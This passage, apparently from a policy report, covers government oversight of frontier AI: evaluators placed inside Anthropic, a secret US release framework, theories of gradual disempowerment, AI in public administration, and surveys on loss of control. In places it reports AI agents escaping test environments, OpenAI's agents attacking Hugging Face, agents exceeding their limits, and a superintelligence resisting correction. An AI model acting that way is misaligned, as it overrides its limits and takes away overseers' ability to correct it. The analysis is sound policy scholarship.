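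These arrangements could give governments some of the information they lack. Someone with an employee's access might notice that a test environment was insecure before an agent escaped from it. The limits on publication also have a legitimate purpose, since a report that explained an unfixed weakness could help attackers.

A delay in publishing an evaluation can matter when models are released quickly. GPT-5.6 went from 20 companies to the whole public in 13 days, so even a two-week delay could keep a warning from officials until after a launch, unless the evaluators could brief them privately first. Redactions are also a problem, because readers cannot tell whether a missing passage was confidential or merely embarrassing.

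METR's evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to have them, and they can oversee it but not control it. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. This overstates their power, because a bank examiner works for a public authority that can order the bank to change course. A law could strengthen the evaluators' position by giving them a right of entry and requiring them to report serious dangers to an agency with power to act.

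### A licensing system without a licensing law

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework required by the June order around 1 August, but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text, the names of the participants and the legal basis, and sued on 1 September. Its account, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), objects that the executive is choosing which companies may release products without any legislation authorizing it to do so.

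Later that month the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On 30 October it refused to release another 30 records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

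Officials have good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers who saw them could train models to do badly on them and so avoid review. That does not explain why officials also hide the legal basis and the rules for choosing trusted partners. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not even know which models the framework covers.

Critics on the left and right say the result amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on the day of GPT-5.6's limited release that the voluntary order had become a system of involuntary approval. Conner makes a similar case in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily.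 But he objects that nobody outside the executive can check how it uses that power. For example, officials could secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other.

Conner calls the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's promise not to require licences. The contradiction is more political than legal, because the promise covers only what the order's section on frontier models authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on export law instead. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

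Informal requests are even harder to review than the letter. A company can challenge an order, but once it agrees to a request it has nothing to appeal against, and it has reason to stay on good terms with officials who will judge its next model. Its customers may never learn why they were left off the list. Congress cannot easily debate a framework it has not seen, nor can voters judge it. The government may therefore have gained control over the companies in a way that makes it less accountable to the public.

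The argument for acting informally is that it is faster. The Commerce Department had Fable 5 offline three days after its release, while Congress can take years to pass a law. But a statute could allow the government to issue a temporary order immediately and require it to justify the order to a judge afterwards. Conner proposes compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. He sees two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these problems.

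### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to have a stronger power than the one it used against his company. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring frontier companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and host evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

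This plan would fill several gaps in export law. It would cover training and internal use, which the June letter did not, and would apply whether or not a user was foreign. Resident evaluators might also have given the government earlier warning of what OpenAI's agents were doing. The waiting period would give testers time to study a model before it sped up the next round of research. It would be hard to enforce, though, because someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger" and check how the company's engineers were using the model.

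David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. Sacks had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025, when he called its strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Tom's Hardware.

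The suspicion is reasonable. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators far more easily than a newcomer, and Anthropic knows its own safety procedures would probably satisfy rules modelled on them. However, the waiting period would mostly burden the companies in the lead, including Anthropic. Congress could also reduce large companies' advantage by applying the rules only to the most capable models and paying for the tests with public money.

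Sacks's objection also applies to the present arrangement. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration previewed its framework mainly to large companies and largely left out open-source developers. A small developer can read a statute, lobby against it and challenge it in court, but it can't do any of this with a seven-page document that only its bigger competitors have seen.

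## The argument that control is lost gradually

In the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals, courts, parliaments and journalists eventually forced governments to change course. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could weaken governments' reasons to yield to such pressure, even if no AI system ever disobeyed an order. Officials, companies and ordinary people would each hand work to machines that did it better or more cheaply, until the state needed little from the people it governed. If this is right, it helps explain how faults in separate agencies could add up to a loss of control over government as a whole.

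### Why governments need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" when it broadly produces what people want. They think states stay aligned in two ways. People deliberately influence them, for example by voting and protesting. States also cannot function without people's work, taxes and cooperation, so a government that treats its population badly enough harms itself. This dependence may matter more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

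Governments depend on their people partly for taxes. Most get the bulk of their revenue from what people earn and spend, which gives them a reason to keep the population educated and productive. If a government raises €80 of every €100 from wages and household spending, a 10% fall in household income costs it about €8. If taxes on AI companies' profits replaced most of that revenue and households supplied only €20, the same fall would cost about €2, so the government would lose much less revenue by neglecting schools.

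Governments also rely on people to use force on their behalf. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse to act against it, and even a dictator has to keep enough of them loyal. Automated surveillance and weapons would make governments less dependent on them, and might let a state stop protests before they began. Officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law. If AI systems drafted and interpreted it instead, the law could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI.

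The closest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and that people who pay no tax take less part in politics. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a new source of revenue does not necessarily undo established institutions. Norway still taxes its people heavily and needs their labour, however, so it is only a partial test of the scenario. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most do no paid work, yet politicians seek their votes. Elections can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need, at least while the state still depends on other people's labour.

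Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss of control. In "relative disempowerment", public services might improve and crime might fall. Elections would continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law meant. In "absolute disempowerment", the state would pursue its own survival and treat human involvement as a source of delay or a security risk. The milder outcome extends things governments already do, but reaching the extreme one would require many further steps. Kulveit and colleagues call the overall risk substantial but do not estimate how likely either outcome is.

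### Competition, and remedies that move the problem

Governments would have three main reasons to adopt AI despite these dangers. A state that kept slower human decision-making in defence or economic planning might fall behind its rivals. AI administrators would also cost less than human ones in the long run. And as long as leaders could control them, AI systems would not take bribes, build their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

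These pressures differ between parts of government. Rivalry with other states hardly affects how a city assesses housing benefit, but cost pressure does. In US federal agencies, staffing cuts have already added to that pressure.

One might expect the economy and culture to hold the state in check. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so companies need people both as staff and as customers. But if AI did most of the work, households would have less money to spend, while AI companies would have more to spend on lobbying and advertising. The tobacco industry used its money in both ways for decades. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the links between economy, culture and state carry harmful influence as readily as helpful influence. An attempt to fix one of the three can therefore weaken another:

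| Remedy | New weakness |
|---|---|
| The state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income | People depend on the state for money, while the state depends less on them |
| The state regulates AI-made media to protect the public | The government gains power over what voters see |
| Citizens get more direct power over laws | Manipulated public opinion affects the law more easily |
| One country restricts AI to keep people in charge | Countries with fewer restrictions become richer and stronger |

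The table lists risks that are not inevitable. Welfare states already have leverage over the people they support, but those people still vote, organise and sue. Kulveit and colleagues favour taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect such measures to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also propose tracking warning signs, such as increasingly complex legislation and a growing role for AI in policy and the courts. They think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of control.

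### Delegation that is hard to take back

*Gradual Disempowerment* mainly explains why a government might stop wanting to respond to its citizens. *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, by the political scientists Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr, explains why a government might lose the ability to respond. It uses principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) gives a task to another (the agent) whose work it cannot fully observe, as when ministers delegate to civil servants.

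Standard principal-agent theory assumes that agents have interests of their own and may shirk. An AI system may have no interests, but biased data or a badly specified goal can still make its output differ from what the government wanted. The theory also assumes that the principal sets the terms. A government buying AI often has to accept a supplier's standard product, and it loses bargaining power once the staff who used to do the work have left. A more expert agent is more useful but also harder to supervise or overrule.

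Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions that follow:

- **Assessability:** whether the principal can find out how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Dependency:** whether the government can still take the task back.
- **Contestability:** whether anyone can effectively challenge a decision and get it corrected.

They call the resulting danger "failure by success". An AI system that works well at first encourages the government to use more AI and keep fewer experts. The public may notice the three problems only later, when reversing course has become expensive. A system that failed at once would do less lasting damage, because the government would still have the staff to replace it. Amsterdam's fraud model, which failed within months, is an example.

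### A survey of how people feel about control

To see how the public might react, Wuttke and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,201 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the responses of 1,198. They recruited participants from an online panel and matched the sample to the population by age, sex and political affiliation, but it was not a random sample. Each participant read three short descriptions of government at work, covering tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, and answered the same questions after each.

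For each subject, participants read one of five randomly assigned versions. In one, human officials did most of the work, slowly and with occasional mistakes. In another, AI did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same benefits of AI, but each added a problem with dependency, contestability or assessability. In the dependency version about taxes, for example, the authority had laid off many of its auditors, and no one still working there could trace the cause of a systematic error.

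Participants rated their agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Higher scores mean a stronger sense of lost control:

| Version | Average score (1 to 7) | Difference from human version, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 | – |
| AI with benefits | 4.50 | 0.25 |
| AI with benefits and dependency | 5.43 | 0.89 |
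| AI with benefits and poor contestability | 5.36 | 0.84 |
| AI with benefits and poor assessability | 5.43 | 0.88 |

The version with only benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, or 0.36 standard deviations, but also increased the sense of lost control. All three versions with problems reduced trust below the level for human officials. The share of people who scored above the midpoint for lost control rose from 45.4% in the version with human officials to 81.6% in the version about dependency. Between 65.6% and 70.5% of those who read about a problem wanted the state to use less AI.

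Loaded wording probably accounts for some of these effects. Participants read that the tax authority was "at the mercy of the AI system" in the dependency version, and about a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus" in the contestability version. The experiment also had no version in which human officials were fast, and none in which they were secretive and impossible to challenge. The rise in trust may therefore reflect quicker refunds, and the fall may reflect bad administration of any kind. Robodebt, which used simple arithmetic, could have provoked a similar reaction.

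Most importantly, the experiment measured only feelings of control. Participants read about an imaginary tax office, which did not change their actual power over the British government. A real agency could improve its appeals without the public noticing, or lose its last experts while satisfaction stayed high.

Feelings matter to the theory of gradual loss because people who feel they are losing control may resist. Participants felt slightly uneasy even about a helpful AI system, which suggests that some people would still object if the service were good. But their trust in government also rose, and a trusted government may find it easier to expand its use of AI. The experiment showed people different descriptions on a single occasion, so it cannot show whether opinion would change over the years as "failure by success" predicts.

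### Albania's AI minister

A government can announce that it has delegated power to AI without doing so. In September 2025, Albania gave a chatbot called Diella the rank of minister and the task of fighting corruption in public procurement. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* that Albania's National Agency for Information Society had created the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

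Diella's title is weak evidence of its actual power over tenders. When the Media and Information Agency published *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated government announcement, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, was still planning to bring AI into procurement, with a target of autumn the following year. Diella has also presented a new model of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, but presenting a policy requires no authority over contracts. 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to join Diella in the new system.

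A year after Diella's appointment, the agency that built it was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern the agency, not decisions made by the chatbot. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. Evidence of rigged tenders would not be enough to prove this claim about the government's motives.

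To show that Albania had really delegated procurement, one would need to know whether the software determines who wins a contract and whether an official can overrule it. Even if it does choose the winners, people would keep much of their power, because an official could write a requirement that only one of five bidders can meet, and a program that scores the bids impartially would still choose that company.

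In *Albania's AI Turn*, Hasanaliaj (2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The available evidence suggests that the people in charge of Diella, Albania's AI minister, are those who build it, write the tender rules and decide when it speaks. The case is therefore poor evidence that a government has lost control to AI, but it does show how a minister who cannot resign, answer questions in parliament or go to prison could draw attention away from officials who can.

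### Whether slow adoption leaves time to respond

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will be limited by how quickly people and organisations change, which is more slowly than the technology. For example, a drug that AI discovers quickly still has to go through clinical trials. Procurement rules, old databases and court challenges could similarly slow change in government. Kapoor and Narayanan made a longer case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

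Slow change would give governments time to notice problems and reform themselves, but this helps only if somebody measures what is disappearing and has a reason to act on it. The theory of gradual loss does not depend on rapid change. An agency with 100 experienced caseworkers that lost 7% of them each year and hired no replacements would have about 48 after ten years and 23 after twenty, though no single year would look like a crisis.

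Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove some obstacles. They call for serious reform of institutions, such as faster drug testing. Such reforms could bring large benefits, but removing obstacles also leaves less time to correct mistakes. They therefore want society to be better able to withstand AI failures it did not prevent, and consider this resilience the most neglected defence.

People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and imagine a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that history suggests people would organise, and that conflict could slow or reverse the trend. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major upheaval even before the technology arrives.

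His criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and the burden-shifting in the table above is part of their answer. But they give much more detail about the pressures towards AI than about opposition through strikes, elections or lawsuits. The cases so far support both sides to some degree. Opposition ended Robodebt, but only after more than four years, and the calculation at fault was simple enough for anyone to check.

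In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that very advanced AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". Even if they are right, the state could need ordinary citizens much less than it does now. A government run by a few thousand officials with AI systems would not be post-human, but the rest of the population might have little power over it.

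### Whether AI could open government to inspection

Modern government is already hard to understand. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to deal with complicated problems, but courts, legislatures and the public then struggle to follow what the experts do. When the US government revised its limit on fine particles in the air, changing that one number took three years. Officials had to process 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page introduction to the rule. At two minutes per comment, one person would need about 13 years of full-time work to read them all.

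Caputo thinks AI could help outsiders examine records like these by translating technical material and finding the assumptions on which a decision depends. He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI themselves:

- The agency would keep a dossier on each system, recording its purpose, versions, tests and monitoring.
- If an update changed the system so much that it amounted to changing a rule, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure.
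- Courts would defer to agencies that had properly audited their systems, instead of deferring to their expertise.

The dossier would have helped in the Netherlands, where nobody had documented the early training of the childcare benefits model. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) adds that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than people. It also points out that lawmakers have long delegated power to agencies more expert than themselves, and have controlled those agencies by limiting their tasks and requiring them to give reasons.

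This answers the worry about assessability well and counts against premise 2, that the systems are opaque. It is weaker against the other steps of the argument. Australian officials had clear legal advice against Robodebt and carried on, so making information easier to find would not have been enough. AI could also deepen dependency if courts and parliaments came to need it to read the government's records. If they used the same company's model as the agency they were checking, they might miss the same errors the agency did.

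### Governments that steered badly before AI

Governments do not reliably do what voters want, so it would be a mistake to compare AI with one that does. Jennifer Pahlka (2024), a specialist in government technology at the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, writes that elected leaders try to steer but "the rudder is loose from the helm". Legislatures pass laws that agencies then fail to carry out as intended.

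She blames a "cascade of rigidity", in which each layer of the bureaucracy turns flexible guidance into stricter instructions. In one example that does not involve AI, a US law on information security lists about 300 protective measures, and software teams should choose the ones that suit their project. But managers who lack the expertise to judge the choice often insist on all of them. This can delay a project by months or years and takes time away from testing, so the software may end up less secure, which is not what the lawmakers wanted.

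Bad administration can also weaken democracy directly. Pahlka cites research from the 1990s by the political scientist Joe Soss, who found that taking part in means-tested benefit programmes made people significantly less likely to vote, and that people judged government in general by how the welfare office treated them. If AI made benefits easier to claim, some of these people might take part in politics again, so refusing to use it could also reduce citizens' influence.

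Her argument shows that control of a government can be lost without AI, and that a human bureaucracy is not automatically under democratic control. But it does not remove the concern that AI could make governments less dependent on people. A government that carries out its laws badly still needs taxpayers, soldiers and caseworkers, who can put pressure on it, while a highly efficient one might not need them.

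Pahlka's main recommendation is to build competence inside government, not just to add or relax rules. This would help with both problems, since staff who can deploy an AI system well are also more likely to notice when it goes wrong. But an agency that buys AI to employ fewer people will find this advice hard to follow.

### Whose control is lost

Automated administration might obey a government more closely than human officials do. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) attributes the danger to a later government that inherits the system. A leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents must normally persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively. If each of 20 officials independently has a 10% chance of refusing or telling a journalist, there is an 88% chance that at least one will do so. An AI system that handles all the cases removes most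 of that protection.

Peterson adds that safeguards can help such a leader. To make AI usable in government, an agency has to turn vague laws into fixed tests that either pass an action or flag it for review. Many actions are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and insiders can submit different versions of a doubtful one until it passes. If each version has a 10% chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give an 88% chance that at least one passes. The figures are illustrative, and real attempts would not be fully independent. Once a version passes, the action looks lawful because it has cleared the official check.

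In Peterson's formal model, once safeguards deter blatant violations, reforms that make a system both easier to audit and more standardised can increase the risk, because bad-faith insiders can learn the boundary more easily. Later democratic governments may also find the system difficult to unwind. This is a mathematical argument about what could happen, not evidence that it has happened. Peterson does not oppose audits or standard procedures, which also protect people from arbitrary officials.

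On this account, control passes from the public to leaders. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to govern without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency". It argues that some decisions belong to a "non-delegable core", for which a human must remain answerable however capable the technology becomes. A named official would at least give courts and voters someone to hold responsible, though this helps little if the courts are weak and the elections unfair.

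*Gradual Disempowerment* lists greater control over the bureaucracy among leaders' reasons for adopting AI, but it suggests that leaders may eventually lose control too, as they come to rely on systems they cannot understand and cannot abandon without falling behind. The case for this is weaker than the case for a shift of power from citizens to leaders. A ruler could use AI for routine administration and still keep the power to choose policy, appoint loyalists and switch systems off. Competition might erode that power in war or finance, where speed matters, but it is hard to see why it would in a welfare office.

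Suppliers could gain power too. A leader who replaced thousands of civil servants with one company's model would no longer have to worry about their objections, but would depend on the company to keep the model running. Citizens might then have to influence a government that could not change what the system did.

The outcomes call for different protections. A stop button helps if a system disobeys its operators, but it doesn't protect citizens from operators who misuse the system. Peterson wants institutions to keep the system visible to overseers while making it harder for insiders to learn how to get around it. One way would be to record every version of an action that officials submit for approval and send the record to a court or ombudsman outside the government's control. A reviewer who saw that 19 versions had been rejected would know to examine the twentieth closely.

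## How officials, advocates and technical researchers describe the danger

Officials, advocates and technical researchers all warn that people could lose control of AI, but they often mean different things. An advocate may be thinking of a claimant who cannot get an answer from a benefits office, a defence official of a weapon that acts before a commander can intervene, and a researcher of a system that nobody can switch off. Opinion surveys are a poor guide to how likely these events are, because there is no record of past cases to judge from. They do help explain why governments prepare for some failures and neglect others.

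### Advocates and the loss of accountability

In early 2021 the journal *Issues in Science and Technology* published "Human-Centered AI", an essay by Ben Shneiderman, a pioneer in the study of how people use computers. He wanted AI that would "amplify, rather than erode, human agency". He also preferred "AI empiricism" to "AI rationalism". By this he meant that people should gather evidence about how systems perform and keep reassessing them.

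The replies appeared that spring as Issues' *Maintaining Control Over AI*. One came from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that compares countries' AI policies against democratic values. The center pointed out that more than 50 countries had endorsed international guidelines with "human-centric" AI as a core goal, but that governments had paid little attention to measuring whether they were meeting it. It recommended that organisations formally assess a system's impact before using it in areas such as hiring, education and public services, and that they publish enough information for outsiders to make their own assessment.

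The center's precedent was electronic surveillance. When Congress first authorised the technique in criminal investigations, it also required law enforcement agencies to produce detailed annual reports on its effectiveness. Fifty years later, congressional committees and the public still found those reports useful. A benefits agency could similarly report how many people its model flagged, how many of those flags investigators confirmed and how many decisions were overturned on appeal. These figures might have exposed Robodebt earlier, when few people knew that others were winning their appeals.

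Another reply, from three academics who edit technology journals for the engineering association IEEE, went further than Shneiderman. They wanted people affected by a system to help design it, and they drafted pledges for everyone involved. Designers would promise to give users "ultimate control" and a means of redress, and regulators would promise to introduce enforceable standards and not to collude with designers.

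These advocates warn that people lose the ability to make institutions answer for their decisions. They blame institutions that adopt systems without examining them, and the remedies they propose are mostly law and good administration. Governments have since adopted some of these remedies, with mixed results. US agencies must now assess high-impact systems, but ICE began using Mobile Fortify before finishing its assessment. Public reporting requirements have worked better, since journalists and researchers found that gap and many others by reading the inventories agencies had to publish.

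### What national security practitioners fear

Officials who work on defence and intelligence worry more about enemies, speed and weapons. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government, half of those for ten years or more.

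Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, and 87% of respondents gave at least 10%. But the middle half of the estimates ran from 15% to 75%, with clusters towards both ends, so relatively few respondents gave answers near the median. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that, at the launch, the lead author called respondents "very confident" that AI would escape human control in this period. That overstates the result, because at least half of them thought it less likely than not.

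Respondents may also have had different events in mind. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. Many of them must have been imagining something well short of a permanent, worldwide loss of control. They might disagree, for example, about whether an AI agent that ignored its limits for a weekend would count as a loss of control.

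In the report's foreword, the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, and the retired general Jack Shanahan write that a majority of respondents already put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave a figure for both the risk and their limit. The majority is 34 of those 56 people (61%), or 31% of everyone surveyed. Nine of the 34 placed the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

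The institute recruited a non-random sample by sending 350 invitations through its professional networks and asking respondents to suggest others. It offered $150 for a completed survey. About 85% of respondents dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs, so the results probably overstate how much the average official thinks about AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue, and that the findings may not apply outside the United States.

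The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligent AI, funded the survey and was a partner in the wider project. The title of a statement it published in November makes its position clear: *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology says that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and a campaigner would be unlikely to have invented the survey's low figures for extinction. A sponsor's interests can still influence which subjects a survey covers, and this one asked at length about superintelligence, catastrophe and loss of control.

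Respondents also ranked their top three threats from AI to US national security. Adversaries' misuse of AI was on 72% of the lists, automated disinformation on 51%, and humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems on 39%. The report describes the 39% as the share of respondents concerned about ceding agency, but the actual share is probably higher, because someone could worry about it and still rank three other threats higher.

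This is close to the theory of gradual disempowerment. In written comments, one respondent feared that nobody would fully understand "what redundancies AI silently eliminated, and what human skills atrophied". Others complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and relied on suppliers whose claims they could not check. When asked whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 48% said this depended entirely on implementation, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

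They favoured two remedies, government testing and a list of decisions that AI must never make. Almost all (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Fewer supported a ban on autonomous military action (70%) or on lethal force without human authorisation (56%).

The survey closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the lead author is sure that this and similar incidents would have influenced the answers.

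When the Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 foreign policy experts about the world in 2035, more than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. This agrees with premise 1 of the argument, that governments deploy AI faster than they learn to supervise it, but the responses are forecasts rather than measurements.

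None of these people speak for the officials who run benefit systems. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department security lead, thought human review was no longer feasible because of a shortage of staff. An official in that position may lose control of an AI system even when no enemy, weapon or unusually capable machine is involved.

### Researchers who expect machines nobody can correct

Some technical researchers fear a permanent loss of control, which most security officials apparently did not have in mind. The International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" only for cases in which people have no clear way to regain it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, holds the bleakest version of this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, argue that developers do not know how to give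 a superintelligent system the goals they intend, and that such a system would prevent people from correcting the mistake. The institute wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

Others share the fear but propose different remedies. In September 2026 the researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called for a pause in training frontier models.

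The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied to Hendrycks that a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. This objection matters because a government could gain too much control over its citizens while restraining AI. It is weaker while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, since inspectors could watch a few data centres and leave everyone else alone. It will become stronger if training gets cheap enough for small groups to do it in secret.

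The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks people can keep control of AI if they choose to. She and Schmitz blame any loss of responsibility on designers and managers, who could instead keep records, name accountable people and buy suitable software. On this view, describing AI as naturally uncontrollable is dangerous because it lets a minister present a bad purchase as an unavoidable result of progress.

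Bryson writes about software that an institution chooses for a defined task, while Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write about a future system more capable than its makers. Their disagreement is therefore less direct than it first appears. Welfare offices may be able to control the programs they buy even if no company could control a superintelligence.

The two positions conflict when an agency builds on a general-purpose model, because the agency has no influence over how the supplier trained it. Bryson could answer that the agency should then restrict the model to tasks where people can check its work, or buy something else. That is sound advice for one agency, but it doesn't address the danger from a model that the agency declines to buy but the supplier still runs, as OpenAI was running its agents when they attacked Hugging Face.

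### How the question changes the answer

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another about how many of them share these fears. University College London ran the largest, in June and July 2024. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe how they emailed 99,516 authors of papers on AI and related subjects and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. (They give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey.)

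Researchers answered one open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and assigned each by hand to up to three categories. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology and worry mainly about how people will use it.

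The same survey shows how much a list of options can affect people's answers. When researchers chose harms from a list taken from a British public survey, the use of data without consent was among their top three, but only 4% mentioned privacy in the open question. Many people evidently consider the use of their data a real harm when reminded of it, but few would name it as their greatest worry.

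The 3% figure also leaves out most answers about control, because the team divided them among several categories. The full results appear in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*:

| Category | Share of answers | Typical worry |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | High-stakes decisions by AI that may not share human interests |
| Black box | 3.8% | Nobody can explain what happens inside a model |
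| Existential risk | 3.4% | A rogue AI takes over |
| Human in the loop | 1.9% | AI makes important decisions with little human involvement |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | People lose agency as AI becomes more capable |

These add up to 14.1%, which is more than malicious use received. The true share is somewhat lower because one answer could fall into two categories. The overlap is probably small, since Karanam reports that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of four kinds of use or misuse, and those four categories add up to 26.8%. A reasonable regrouping of the answers could make loss of control one of the leading worries in the survey. It would still be a minority concern, and the group would include people worried about an unexplained loan refusal as well as people worried about extinction.

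In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to its *FAQ*, the survey used four different wordings to ask for the probability of extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three wordings and 10% for the fourth.

The 3% and the 5% do not conflict, because the first is a share of people and the second is a probability. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%, but each worries more about something more likely, such as fake news. None of them would name extinction if asked an open question about their greatest worry. Their median estimate of its probability would still be 5%, and a journalist could accurately report either result.

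The open question allows only one main worry, so it cannot show how many people take other dangers seriously. People can answer the probability question with a number even if they have never thought about the subject. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions did not specify how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers think the risk is real.

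For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people, mostly at leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The fear is that AI systems will design successively better AI systems until people can no longer follow what is happening. In 18 interviews, people said that this would make other dangers worse, and in 17 they feared that regulators and other institutions could not adapt in time.

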